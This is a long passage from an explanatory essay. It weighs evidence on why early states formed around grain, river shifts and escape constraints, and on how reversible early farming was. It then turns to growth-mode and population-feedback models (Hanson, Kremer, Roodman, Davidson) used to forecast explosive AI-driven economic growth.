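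Cook and colleagues did not re-examine the tests that Mayshar and colleagues ran on other data. One test covers the territories of 159 present-day countries in AD 450. For each territory, they used the wild relatives of crops to judge which plants people could have domesticated. Territories with wild relatives of cereals but none of roots or tubers scored 0.50 higher on a hierarchy scale from 0 to 1, on which the average was 0.38. Territories with both kinds scored no higher than those with neither. This is hard to explain if hierarchy depended on more food, since people with both kinds of crop had more ways to produce it. The result held when the researchers left out any one continent.

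Ancient cities show a similar pattern. When the land is divided into squares of one degree of latitude by one of longitude, 21% of the squares with wild relatives of cereals alone had a city by AD 400, compared with 1.3% of the rest. But many of these squares are close together, so people could have copied cities from their neighbours.

The Columbian Exchange provides a better test because it changed the available crops while the land stayed the same. After 1492, maize, potatoes, sweet potatoes and cassava reached the Old World, and cereals such as wheat and rice reached the Americas. Mayshar and colleagues followed 151 present-day countries from AD 1000 to 1950. Where the advantage of cereals increased by one standard deviation, hierarchy rose by 0.19 on the scale from 0 to 1. Changes in land productivity had no clear effect. European conquest happened at the same time, but leaving out colonies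 reduced the effect by only about a third. This is the strongest evidence that the crop itself mattered, though it concerns the growth of states in recent centuries, not the first states.

Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, tried to establish whether grain farming or the state came first. They placed 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages and used it to estimate how often societies gained or lost grain farming, states, taxes and writing. Grain was the main crop in 84% of states and 52% of other societies. In the best-fitting model, societies without grain never became states. Taxes tended to appear after grain farming, and writing after taxes.

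The same method gives little support to the idea that a surplus from intensive farming, which uses irrigation or fertilizer, created states. Intensive farming doubled the estimated rate at which societies became states, but having a state raised the estimated rate of adopting intensive farming sixfold. Rulers may therefore have caused much of the increase in output.

Fourteen states in the data did not have grain as their main crop, and ten of them relied on roots or tubers. Most were small states in tropical Africa. These exceptions contradict the strict claim that only grain can support a state, and the model can account for them only if they formed with grain and later gave it up. Opie and Atkinson found no link between grain and states among 241 related societies in sub-Saharan Africa.

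A critique, *Bayesian phylogenetic analyses cannot be used to test hypotheses*, argues that the method cannot identify what caused states to form. One reason for caution is that neighbours copy crops and institutions from each other, while a language tree mainly tracks inheritance from ancestors. Most of Opie and Atkinson's results held when they assumed that states, taxes and writing had appeared recently in each language family, but the link between grain and taxes became weak, and it rested on only 83 societies. Their percentages are useful evidence that grain and states go together, but the estimated order of events is much less certain.

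### States where the river left

Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring (2023), in *The Economic Origins of Government*, propose that people formed the first states because they needed something separate communities could not provide. Their evidence comes from southern Iraq, where rainfall was too low for crops. After about 3500 BC the region's marshes dried out, and farmers depended on the rivers. Around 2850 BC a river burst its banks and changed course, probably within weeks, leaving some farmland dry.

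Farmers beside a river could dig short channels by themselves. When the river shifted away, they needed long canals that crossed the land of several communities, which had to agree on routes, labour and shares of water. If states arose to organize such work, they should have formed where the river had moved away. If they arose because elites wanted to seize crops, that dry land should have attracted elites least.

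Allen and colleagues divided the region into 1,374 squares, each 5 km across, and followed them through five periods from 3900 to 2700 BC. They compared how the share of squares under a state changed among squares that lost the river and among squares whose access to water stayed the same. For example, if the share rose from 2% to 20% in the first group and from 2% to 6% in the second, the estimated effect would be 18 minus 4, or 14 percentage points.

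After the river moved, squares that lost it were an estimated 14 percentage points more likely to be under a state, compared with an average of 6% across all squares and periods. The increase came entirely from new states, not the expansion of old ones. These squares were also 12 points more likely to have a canal, and the nearest city was 11 points more likely to have a defensive wall. The chance that clay tablets from that city recorded tribute doubled. Before the river moved, squares that later lost it had followed similar trends to those that didn't. Rain in the mountains of Turkey and Syria probably caused the shift, so local politics is an unlikely explanation.

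The tablets also give some idea of how these governments worked. Extended families, or lineages, had long settled their own disputes and organized local work. The new ruler, the *lugal*, led a group of lineages much as a family head led a single one. He had little direct power over individuals and relied on lineage heads for labour and tribute. This looks more like a federation of families than the controlling state that Scott describes.

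The main result, however, depends on a single river shift. One new state covered many neighbouring squares, so there were far fewer independent cases than squares, although Allen and colleagues allowed for this in their statistics. A record of tribute also cannot show whether people paid willingly. Families who had lost their water may have accepted a ruler because they would otherwise have had to abandon farming.

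### How grain and canals could both matter

The Iraqi evidence can be reconciled with the theory that states arose to seize grain, because the two studies compare different things. Mayshar and colleagues compare regions with different crops, while Allen and colleagues compare places within one region where farmers grew the same cereals. Grain therefore cannot explain why some of those places formed states before others. It could have made lasting taxation possible across southern Iraq, while the need for canals could have determined where people first accepted a government.

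A government that people set up for their own benefit can later exploit them. Suppose a household gets 4 units of food a year by herding and 12 by farming beside a canal. It is better off farming as long as the ruler takes less than 8. The first ruler might ask for 2 to maintain the canal, and a successor might demand 7. The household would still stay, even though the ruler now takes most of the extra food it gets by farming.

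Allen and colleagues accept that rulers could turn their powers to repression. But they also followed southern Iraq through later empires, up to AD 1950, and found that canals remained more likely where rivers had moved away, so governments were still providing something in return. The historian Karl Wittfogel had earlier argued that complex irrigation required a state, which then became repressive. Allen and colleagues cite research linking a history of irrigation to autocracy today, which fits his theory but does not show how the first canal-builders lived.

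### People who could not leave

Rulers can take more from people who have worse alternatives elsewhere. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro made this idea central to a theory in 1970, arguing that people have little to gain by fleeing good land surrounded by poor land. His main contrast was between the Amazon, where a defeated village could move to another patch of forest, and the narrow valleys of coastal Peru, where desert, mountains and sea left the losers of a war nowhere to go. They had to submit and pay tribute. Hostile neighbours can also trap people by occupying all the land nearby.

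In the canal example, a ruler can take almost 8 units from a household that could get 4 by herding. If drought or enemies reduce the return from herding to 1, the ruler can take almost 11, even though the household's crop and the ruler's army have not changed.

Scott's theory does not easily explain why so many people stayed in the early states if life outside was better and escape was common. Carneiro's theory helps to explain this, because desert and enemies could have kept people in without walls or guards. Where the surrounding land was good, rulers would have needed to use more force or offer more. Carneiro's theory also helps to explain why states formed so late, since early farmers could still move to empty land.

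Allen and colleagues cite several studies that found that states formed where it was harder for people to leave. The blog post *The Origins of States* reports similar research by David Schönholzer and Pieter François, who think states arose in rich environments with few good alternatives nearby, rather than because of the type of crop. The post adds that their account leaves out the capture of slaves and concubines.

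The effects of crops and escape routes are hard to separate in the ancient cases. The Nile, the Euphrates and the Indus all had good cereal land beside desert, so both theories predict early states there. The Columbian Exchange helps separate the two effects because it changed which crops a region could grow but not its geography. The link between cereals and hierarchy after 1500 suggests that crops had some effect of their own, even if the difficulty of leaving did more to create the first states.

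### What critics accept and reject

Archaeobotanists, who study ancient plant remains, agree that cereals are easier to tax than tubers but doubt that early states relied on them as heavily as Scott suggests. Charred grain survives well and is easy to identify. People often mashed or roasted tubers, which leaves little trace, so archaeologists probably underestimate tuber consumption. Maya farmers grew manioc (cassava) as well as maize, and bone chemistry at several Maya sites shows no clear rise in maize eating as states formed. In China, the large states of the second millennium BC used rice, wheat, soybeans and livestock as well as millet, which people had domesticated thousands of years earlier.

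Some tubers could also be stored. Manioc can last up to 16 weeks in an underground chamber, and people in the Andes freeze-dried potatoes using cold nights and strong sun. Drying gave the potatoes the qualities that made grain easy to tax, which supports the idea of appropriability. A state's subjects therefore did not have to eat mostly grain. Grain made taxation easier, but it did not always bring people under a state. Farmers on the Tibetan plateau grew wheat and barley beyond the reach of any government, and in the Philippines intensive rice farming helped the Ifugao resist Spanish rule.

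Another objection is that many early rulers taxed labour. If a ruler can order each household to work 60 days a year on royal land or a temple, it matters little whether the household grows wheat or cassava in its own garden. This weakens the claim that only cereals can support taxation. It weakens the idea of legibility less, because officials still had to know how many workers each village had and who had failed to appear. Grain also remained useful because rulers could store it and use it to feed large groups of workers.

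Historians disagree about how much early states depended on slaves. Ration lists do not always show whether the workers were slaves, debtors or free people doing a period of compulsory work. In the Iraqi case, lineages seem to have organized much of the labour themselves. War captives and deported populations are good evidence that some early states used force to get workers, but not that captives did most of the work or that a state could not have survived without them.

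Critics also object that Scott generalizes from Mesopotamia and from unusually controlling governments, such as China's short-lived Qin dynasty. Walls are a poor test of whether a state existed, since Anyang in China and Teotihuacan in Mexico were centres of powerful early states but had no city walls. Where walls did exist, their purpose is often unclear. Allen and colleagues count them as a public service, while Scott emphasizes confinement, but the same wall could keep raiders out and taxpayers in.

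The evidence for public services more seriously challenges Scott's general picture of states as oppressive. Canals, protection and the settling of disputes could have made subjects better off than they would have been without a government. Scott's account explains why people first accepted rulers less well than it describes what rulers could do once people depended on stored grain and had nowhere else to go.

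### Life outside states and after their collapse

For a long time most people lived outside states, and Scott argues that many of them did so by choice. They could combine farming with herding, hunting and fishing, which gave them a more varied diet and less drudgery, and they paid no taxes. He describes the two thousand years before the first states as something of a golden age for such mixed ways of life. Later "barbarians" could also trade with states. Some served as mercenaries, which strengthened the states and eventually helped them overcome their independent neighbours.

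This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Laws against running away show that some subjects wanted to leave, but they don't show how many left or how they fared. Those who fled were probably the people with the most to gain, such as slaves and debtors, so their choice is weak evidence about the average subject. People on the borders also prospered partly because they traded with states, so it is uncertain whether everyone would have lived as well without them.

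Scott applies the same reasoning to collapse, which he describes as the break-up of an oppressive state into smaller communities and sometimes calls an "emancipation". Guy Middleton, an archaeologist who reviewed the book, agrees that collapse may have been good for many people. If the ruler in the earlier tax example did nothing useful and then disappeared, each of the 75 farmers would keep 12.5 units instead of 10, and would stay better off until the population grew back. But if bandits moved in or nobody cleared the canals, farmers could lose more food than they had paid in tax.

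Collapse was therefore more likely to be a relief for farmers who relied on rain and could defend themselves than for those who depended on irrigation in a desert. Ruined palaces and lost writing show what happened to rulers and scribes. To learn what happened to everyone else, it would be much better to compare skeletons and houses from ordinary villages in the same valley before and after a collapse.

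## How far early farming could be reversed

People who fled an early state could stop paying taxes without giving up farming. Giving up farming was harder, and the claim that the transition was a trap depends on how much harder. A return to foraging could become impossible if the population had outgrown the wild food supply, if people had lost foraging skills and wild habitats, or if neighbours had occupied the land foragers would need.

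### When a group could still leave

In the Rhineland, the early farming population peaked at about 0.6 people per square km, according to *Approaching prehistoric demography*. If foragers lived at a twentieth of that density, the ratio in LaPolice and colleagues' simulations, 10,000 square km would support 6,000 farmers but only 300 foragers. Suppose 300 people take up farming there and their numbers grow:

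| People in the region | Share that wild food could feed | Time to reach this size at 1% growth a year | Time at 0.04% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100% | – | – |
| 600 | 50% | 70 years | 1,700 years |
| 1,500 | 20% | 160 years | 4,000 years |
| 6,000 | 5% | 300 years | 7,500 years |

A population growing at 1% a year doubles in three generations, and half of it would then have to die or move away before the rest could live on wild food. At the prehistoric average of 0.04%, doubling takes 1,700 years. Farming therefore probably became irreversible much sooner for pioneers on new land than for people in the places where it began.

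These figures apply to a whole population, but a few households could return to foraging much later, as long as most of their neighbours kept farming. If 6,000 farmers used a tenth of the region and nobody lived on the rest, the unused land could support 270 foragers, so about one farmer in 22 could leave. A community could also return to foraging gradually by having fewer children. But a decline of 1% a year from 6,000 people to 300 would take about 300 years, and neighbours whose numbers were still growing could take the emptying land first.

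Lost foraging skills and habitats were probably less of an obstacle to giving up farming while people still foraged part of the time. A community that relied entirely on crops could lose its knowledge of wild foods within a generation or two. Farmers also cleared woodland, but woodland can recover. Stevens and Fuller (2015) report in *Alternative strategies to agriculture* that trees around one lake in western Ireland grew back completely after people left in about 3300 BC.

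Neighbours could end even a successful return to foraging. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Diamond describes the Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, whose Polynesian ancestors were farmers. Tropical crops would not grow in the cold climate, so the Moriori lived by hunting, fishing and gathering. Abundant seals, fish and shellfish along the coast supported about 2,000 people, at more than three times the peak population density of the Rhineland farmers. In 1835, about 900 Māori from New Zealand, where people farmed, invaded the islands and killed or enslaved the Moriori.

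### Slow domestication and part-time farming

If growing crops had quickly made people dependent on them, the crops should have changed quickly too. In 1990 Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies estimated from experiments that people harvesting with sickles could have domesticated wheat and barley within 200 years, and perhaps within 20 to 30. Dorian Fuller and colleagues measured excavated cereals and found that domestication took thousands of years.

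The difference implies that early cultivation put very little selective pressure on the plants. Suppose plants whose ears stay whole rise from 1% of a crop to 99%. Their ratio to the other plants rises from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801. Wheat and barley mostly fertilize themselves, so the trait passes to nearly all of a plant's offspring, and the ratio grows by about the same proportion each year. The change would take 30 years if the trait had an advantage of about 36% a year, and 3,000 years if the advantage were only about 0.3%.

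People could have slowed domestication by harvesting before the grain was ripe, gathering fallen grain, or replacing poor seed with grain from wild stands. They could have done the first two even if they lived mostly on what they grew. Slow domestication therefore suggests that the crops could still survive without people, but it is weaker evidence that people could manage without the crops.

Other evidence suggests that many communities did not depend on crops. *A systematic review of wild grass exploitation* reports that many scholars now see the start of farming in the Near East as a long process that differed from area to area. In 2001 the archaeologist Bruce Smith introduced the term "low-level food production" for societies between foraging and full farming. Some tended only wild plants, while others grew domesticated crops that provided less than about 30% to 50% of their calories.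 Smith argued that these economies were often stable and successful, and that it was a mistake to treat them as a brief stage on the way to farming. In eastern North America they lasted about four thousand years.

Colledge, Conolly and colleagues (2019), in *Neolithic population crash in northwest Europe associated with agricultural crisis*, describe a shorter example from the Netherlands, where wetland communities farmed on a small scale from about 6,550 to 5,350 years ago. Radiocarbon dates show no sign there of the population boom that followed the arrival of farming in Britain and Scandinavia. Without a boom, these communities could probably have gone back to living on wild food long after their neighbours no longer could.

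### Whether people farmed part-time by choice

In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow treat this long middle period as evidence of freedom. They argue that many early cultivators practised "play farming", growing some crops without letting the work take over their lives. One method was to sow in the silt left by the yearly flood of a river or lake. The flood does much of the soil preparation, and the best plots can shift from year to year, which makes permanent ownership difficult.

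Graeber and Wengrow argue that people also moved between social orders. One of their examples is the Nambikwara of Brazil, whom the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss described in the 1940s. The Nambikwara gardened in villages during the rainy season and split into small foraging bands in the dry season. Chiefs gave orders while the bands were travelling but had to rely on persuasion in the villages. Graeber and Wengrow think people who changed their arrangements every year knew they had alternatives, and could refuse or abandon farming as a political choice.

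The historian Walter Scheidel objected in 2022 that the book gives too much weight to ideas and too little to material conditions, so it cannot explain why farming and states eventually spread almost everywhere. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argued in the New York Review of Books that it sometimes draws firm conclusions about political life from thin archaeological evidence. The Nambikwara example is also weaker than it looks, because their movements followed the rains, and people who change their way of life on the same schedule every year may have little choice about it.

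Graeber and Wengrow are right that thousands of years of part-time farming contradict the idea that the first sowing trapped anyone. But archaeologists can find out what people grew much more easily than why they grew it. A group that stayed small because many of its children died would have kept the option of foraging just as well as one that valued its freedom. That option also depended on there being enough wild food for everyone, so population growth could remove it even if nobody's ideas changed.

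### The disappearance of cereals in Britain

Graeber and Wengrow use Britain as an example because the builders of Stonehenge may have descended from people who had stopped growing cereals. The idea comes from Stevens and Fuller (2012), who argue in *Did Neolithic farming fail?* that cereal growing reached Britain around 4000 BC but did not last. They think Britons lived mainly by herding from about 3300 to 1500 BC.

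The evidence is more than 700 radiocarbon dates taken directly from crops and wild food plants. The number of dates on cereals fell to about 13% of its earlier level and then to almost nothing, while the number on wild plants, mostly hazelnut shells, fell only to 30%. Both fell because the population shrank, perhaps to a quarter of its peak, but wild plants became more important relative to cereals.

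Stevens and Fuller blame a colder, wetter climate for poor harvests. Farmers on the Scottish islands responded by growing more barley, which tolerates cold better than wheat does, and kept doing so until about 2850 BC. People in most of mainland Britain turned to herding and wild food. Communities seem to have had some choice, since they responded to the same climate in different ways.

In *Did Late Neolithic farming fail or flourish?*, Bishop (2015) objects that the importance of crops probably varied from place to place, and points to Scottish sites with later cereals. Stevens and Fuller checked 13 of these sites on the mainland and found that only four clearly had more than ten grains. Three of the four dated to 3400–2900 BC, so Stevens and Fuller accepted that cereals had declined more slowly there than they first thought. They also found two later dates on barley from another site, which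 hints that a few farmers still grew it after 3000 BC.

A few grains are unreliable evidence that people at a site ate cereals, because later grain can work its way down into older pits. Marshall, Pelling and colleagues (2023), in *Radiocarbon Dating of Carbonised Plant Macrofossils*, dated nine cereal grains from Durrington Walls, where the builders of Stonehenge probably lived in about 2500 BC. The oldest grain was about a thousand years younger than the settlement, and the youngest were only a few centuries old. This removes much of the evidence for cereals at the site but does not show that its residents ate none. *The Veggie Options at the Stonehenge Feast* (2026) reports that archaeologists are re-examining the site's plant remains.

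A lack of charred grain doesn't always mean that people ate no cereals. *Neolithic culinary traditions revealed by cereal, milk and meat lipids in pottery* reports traces of wheat in cooking pots from artificial islands in Scotland, in a region where charred wheat is almost absent. These pots date from about 3600 to 3300 BC, before most of the proposed gap, so they don't show that people ate cereals later.

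In a second reply, *Summed radiocarbon probability distributions from cereal grains* (2015), Bishop also argues that the number of radiocarbon-dated cereals is not a suitable guide to how important crops were. Archaeologists choose which remains to date, and some periods attract more interest than others. Stevens and Fuller answer that Stonehenge's period has attracted plenty of research, and that hazelnut shells from it are common enough to date. This is a good reply for Britain as a whole, though the method could still miss small areas where farming continued.

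Crop failure explains the start of the decline better than its length. Warmer conditions returned in about 3200 BC, but cereals stayed rare in much of Britain for some 800 years. People may have come to prefer herding, or they may have tried to grow cereals and repeatedly failed. *The Beaker phenomenon and the genomic transformation of northwest Europe* (2018), by Iñigo Olalde and colleagues, reports that migrants arriving from the continent after about 2450 BC replaced roughly 90% of Britain's ancestry within a few centuries. The people who returned to growing cereals were therefore largely descended from these migrants.

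People in Britain also gave up crops but not farming, since they kept cattle and pigs throughout. Even a population at a quarter of its peak may have been too large to live on wild food alone. In the 10,000 square km example, it would still be five times too large.

### Foragers who outlasted farmers on Gotland

Ancient DNA showed that Gotland's farmers and its foragers, known as the Pitted Ware culture, had mostly different ancestors. Archaeologists had suggested that they were a single population that farmed in some seasons and hunted seals and fished in others, which had made Gotland look like a good example of people moving in and out of farming.

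The foragers were therefore not simply farmers who had given up farming. But roughly 30% of their ancestry resembled that of the island's farmers, so some of their ancestors had probably farmed or lived among farmers. Most of this mixing happened before the foragers' time on Gotland, but Fraser and colleagues found a few individuals with more recent farmer ancestors, who could have joined the foragers on the island. They found no relatives across the two groups.

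Researchers do not know why the farmers' culture had disappeared by about 2700 BC. The farmers may have left, died out (perhaps partly from plague) or joined the foragers. If many joined the foragers, later Pitted Ware burials should show a rise in farmer ancestry, but researchers have not yet tested enough of them. The farmers themselves are even harder to study, because archaeologists have confirmed only one of their stone tombs on the island.

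The best-supported reading is that foragers outlasted farmers, not that farmers chose to forage. Farming did not disappear completely, since grindstones and the bones of domestic animals appear at later Pitted Ware sites. Elsewhere in the northern Baltic, coastal foragers took up cultivation about 5,000 years ago, according to *Maritime Hunter-Gatherers Adopt Cultivation at the Farming Extreme of Northern Europe*. They could evidently add crops to the food they got from the sea without depending on them.

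### Booms and busts across Europe

Many European populations shrank a few centuries after farming arrived. Stephen Shennan and colleagues identified this pattern in radiocarbon dates in 2013. Some of the populations may have fallen by 30% to 60%. In northwest Europe, the population grew quickly between about 5,950 and 5,550 years ago, fell until about 5,250 years ago, and then stayed low for centuries.

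Early farmers also abandoned individual settlements. In the Rhineland, a typical early farming settlement began with four houses and grew to between seven and ten over six generations. It stayed at that size for about a century, and then people abandoned it over two or three generations.

Exhausted soil could have forced farmers to leave. Colledge and colleagues studied crops and weeds from 100 sites in northwest Europe. Weeds that tolerate soil poor in nitrogen rose from 18% of weed records at the start of the decline to 43% about 500 years later. Einkorn wheat fell from about half of the samples to none in the next 250 years, though that later period had only 12 samples. The results suggest that farmers had worn out their soil or moved to poorer land.

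Researchers disagree about how much climate affected early farming populations. Shennan's team found no consistent link between climate and population across Europe, while *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* reports that population cycles followed changes in solar activity and climate. In northwest Europe, populations stayed low after a cold, wet period ended, which Colledge and colleagues take as a sign that damaged soil mattered at least as much as climate.

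Violence is another possible cause of the population busts. In *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe*, Kondor, Bennett and colleagues (2023) simulated farming villages across the continent. When climate was the only cause of change, populations rose and fell too quickly and too little to match the radiocarbon dates, even when the researchers doubled the effect of climate. The match was much better when crowding led to fighting and winning villages then attacked others. However, large population losses are partly built into the model, because a village that loses to an attacker disappears. The simulation shows only that war could have caused the busts.

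None of these explanations involves people leaving farming because they preferred to forage. Most survivors seem to have kept farming, but with more livestock and a narrower range of crops. Southern Scandinavia is a partial exception. Colledge and colleagues cite research finding that a cooling climate reduced harvests there and contributed to a revival of communities that lived by hunting and fishing. Elsewhere, some of the apparent population losses may have been farmers moving to another region, since radiocarbon dates cannot show whether people emigrated or died.

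### Why local reversals did not end farming

Regions could lose crops repeatedly without farming disappearing, because neighbours still had seed, animals and the knowledge to use them. Suppose that in each century, each of ten regions has a 5% chance of losing its crops if it has them, and a 20% chance of getting them back from a neighbour if it doesn't. In the long run, each region lacks crops a fifth of the time (5 ÷ (5 + 20)). If the losses are independent, the chance that all ten lack crops at once is about 1 in 10 million. A severe change in climate could affect many regions together and make the real risk higher, but a single surviving region could be enough to start farming again.

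Population figures fit this picture. *Approaching prehistoric demography* notes that the population swings that emptied Rhineland settlements are minor across areas of about 150,000 square km, and Kondor and colleagues find that Europe's booms and busts occurred on top of a long-term rise. Britain's return to cereals also shows how a region could recover crops from outside. There is less evidence for individual households, because a family that abandoned its fields would have left few traces. According to Inference, Scott argues that early farmers regularly went back to foraging after floods, droughts, epidemics and raids. This is plausible where they still had wild land nearby, but archaeologists cannot say how many farmers did so.

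Humanity may have been able to return to foraging for thousands of years after farming began. Scott cites estimates that the world's population grew only from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 5 million in 5000 BC. If wild food had supported the first 4 million, it could in principle have fed at least four-fifths of the people alive in 5000 BC, whereas 4 million is about 0.05% of today's population. The estimates are rough, and farmers in crowded valleys could not have spread evenly across the world's wild land. But the estimates suggest that farming became irreversible for humanity well after people first sowed cereals, as populations grew and farmers occupied more of the best land.

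## The farming revolution in forecasts of AI-driven growth

The world's population grew slowly in the first few thousand years of farming, but over two million years, farming and the Industrial Revolution look like the two great rises in the growth rate. Forecasters who ask whether AI could cause a third read this history in two ways. The economist Robin Hanson sees long periods of steady growth, with jumps in the growth rate between them. The economist Michael Kremer and the researcher David Roodman see a growth rate that rises smoothly as the world's population or economy grows.

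### Hanson's three growth modes

A growth mode is a long period in which the world economy's doubling time stays roughly constant. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson fitted a series of these modes to 54 estimates of world output since 2 million BC. Most of the estimates came from Brad DeLong, who had derived the older ones from population figures. Hanson measured output as the number of people it could support at a subsistence income.

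Each mode is an exponential curve, and a formula combines the old mode (x) with the new one (y):

output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

The power a controls how sudden the change is. If a is very large, output follows whichever mode is bigger and the growth rate switches almost at once. If a is close to 0, the growth rate rises slowly. Hanson fitted the doubling times, starting levels and powers to the data. The best fit for a was 2.4 for the change to farming, which is fairly sharp, and 0.094 for the change to industry, which is very gradual. Hanson suggests that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, while better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming.

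| Mode | Doubling time | Growth per year | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | AD 2020 |

The foraging figure is easy to check. Hanson starts with about 10,000 people, and Scott estimates that there were 4 million by 10,000 BC. That is a 400-fold increase, or 8.6 doublings, in two million years, so each doubling took about 230,000 years on average.

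The late date for farming also makes sense. If farmers at first produced 1% of the world's output and doubled their output every 909 years, while foragers' output hardly grew, the farmers would need about 6,000 years to catch up. A new growth mode can therefore exist for a long time before it noticeably affects total output.

### A doubling time of two weeks

The change from foraging to farming made growth about 246 times faster (doubling times of 224,000 ÷ 909 years), and the change to industry made it 144 times faster (909 ÷ 6.3). If another jump of this size occurred, the economy's doubling time would fall from 6.3 years, or about 2,300 days, to between 9 and 16 days. Hanson also considered an earlier "mode", in which the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years. Growth became about 152 times faster between that mode and foraging, and another jump of that size would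 give a doubling time of 15 days.

To estimate when this might happen, Hanson assumed that the industrial mode would last for as many doublings as farming or foraging did, which would put the next transition in about 2067 or 2075. He called these suggestions "fantastic", but argued that forecasts of the earlier transitions would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand.

Three growth modes provide only two jumps, and the number of modes depends on the formula. When Hanson added exponential curves together, the best fit had four modes, including an extra one between farming and industry. Its average error was 1.8%, compared with 1.7% for the three-mode version, but its forecasts for the next doubling time ranged from about 18 days to 4 years. The two formulas fit the data almost equally well, so the data cannot justify a forecast as precise as two weeks.

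The 6.3-year doubling time is also an estimate of the rate that growth was approaching. When Hanson wrote, output was doubling about every 15 years, which in his model was the middle of a slow transition. World output has recently grown by around 3% a year, doubling in about 23 years, and has not reached the predicted 11.6%. If the true industrial doubling time is 15 years, growth sped up 61-fold between the farming and industrial eras, and another speedup of that size would give a doubling time of about 90 days.

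The first jump is uncertain too. Only two of Hanson's estimates are for dates before 10,000 BC, and an average over two million years can hide long periods of faster growth. The foragers whom Zahid and colleagues studied, for example, doubled in number about every 1,700 years. Part of the apparent jump could therefore come from the end of the ice age, or from population crashes that repeatedly cancelled earlier foragers' growth.

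A forecaster in 1700 who knew only about the jump to farming would have predicted a new doubling time of 3.7 years (909 ÷ 246). That is several times too short, but closer to what happened than the farming era's 909 years. The method is therefore more useful for warning that growth can jump than for predicting the size or timing of the jump.

### More people and more ideas

Kremer's 1993 theory explains why growth might speed up without separate growth modes. In it, each person has a small chance of coming up with a useful idea that everyone can then use, so a larger population improves technology faster. If income per person stays constant, as in the Malthusian model, better technology allows a larger population, which has still more ideas.

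In the simplest version, technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. Population then also grows at a rate proportional to its own size:

dp/dt = kp²

Here p is population and k is a constant. The solution is:

p(t) = p₀ ÷ (1 − kp₀t)

The bottom of this fraction reaches zero when t = 1/(kp₀), so the population becomes infinite on a definite date. The growth rate doubles whenever the population doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, then 250, and so on, so all the doublings fit into 2,000 years. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time, so the population never becomes infinite.

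A more general equation describes output, Y:

dY/dt = cY^(1+b)

The growth rate of output, Y, is cYᵇ, where c is a constant. If b is 0, growth is exponential, and if b is above 0, output becomes infinite after 1 ÷ (b × the current annual growth rate) years. With growth of 3% a year and b equal to 0.5, that is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a post for the funder Open Philanthropy, built on the work of Kremer and Hanson. Roodman's model includes random shocks, so it produces a range of possible futures. The latest version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026), finds that an explosion in world output is "all but inevitable", with 2047 as the median year. Roodman contrasts this with a forecast based on current conditions, in which population growth slows and the economy grows by 2.5% a year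 or less.

An infinite economy is impossible, so the equation must stop holding before that date. In the 2020 version of the paper, Roodman noted that adding natural resources to the model removes the infinities, but that an explosion can then turn into a collapse. On this reading, the long record is evidence that the world economy is unstable, and the explosion date is not a literal prediction.

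Roodman reports that most of the historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. If the predicted ranges were accurate, only about a fifth of them should fall there. History may have been less random than the model implies, or the people who estimated ancient output may have smoothed out its ups and downs.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

Kremer found that larger populations grew faster over most of the past million years, but a reader commenting on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* points out that this pattern ended about two centuries ago. As people became richer, they stopped using extra income to raise more children. Kremer changed his model to allow for this.

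In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) used the fall in births to explain why world growth sped up over 10,000 years while income per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady rate for the last 150. Ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so steady progress requires more and more researchers. Once extra output no longer led to extra people, growth could continue, but nothing made it accelerate. Davidson makes the same point in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a response to Roodman's forecast of a 50% chance that growth would reach 30% a year by 2043. A model that includes both the earlier acceleration and the fall in births does not produce this forecast unless something else restores the feedback from output to new ideas.

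### AI in the place of people

AI could restore the loop if it did the work of people, including research. Extra output would pay for more computers, the computers would run more AI workers, and the AI workers would produce more output and ideas. A human researcher takes more than twenty years to grow up and train, but a company can copy a trained AI as soon as it has the computers to run it. Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year and asks whether it could happen by 2100.

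A standard formula for output shows the difference this makes:

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

Here A is technology, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. If capital doubles while labour stays the same, output rises by only 32%, because each worker gains less from a second machine than from the first. But if machines can do all the work, doubling the machines doubles output. The economy can then grow at a steady rate without any new ideas, and growth speeds up if the machines also improve technology.

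The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that this result follows trivially from the assumptions. If doubling the machines yields slightly less than double the output, diminishing returns eventually slow growth, but if it yields slightly more, output accelerates towards infinity. A forecast that depends on such a small difference is fragile.

Roodman answers this kind of objection by arguing that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. Permanently steady growth without outside help requires returns to be exactly balanced, while acceleration requires only that they exceed that point. But this does not show whether returns in an economy with advanced AI would be above or below it. If people still had to do even a few essential tasks, such as approving new medicines, those tasks could slow everything that depended on them.

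Coefficient Giving's summary of the argument adds a simpler case for taking explosive growth seriously. The growth rate has risen greatly in the past, and economists do not fully understand why, so they should not be confident that it won't do so again. This is a good reason to give explosive growth some probability, but it does not show when such growth would happen or that AI would cause it.

### How much the ancient figures can support

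Scholars estimate the world's population in 5000 BC from scattered evidence, such as settlements and the land available, and fill in the places and centuries for which they have none. Estimates of ancient output depend on further assumptions. DeLong assumed that income per person was roughly constant for most of history, and calculated it from the rate of population growth. A graph of ancient output is therefore largely a graph of population, and cannot independently confirm a theory that assumes constant income.

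The problem is smaller for theories about population alone. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that population growth would have produced the accelerating pattern in world output between AD 1 and 1973 even if the surplus per person had never risen. But this period includes the Industrial Revolution, which could produce much of the pattern by itself.

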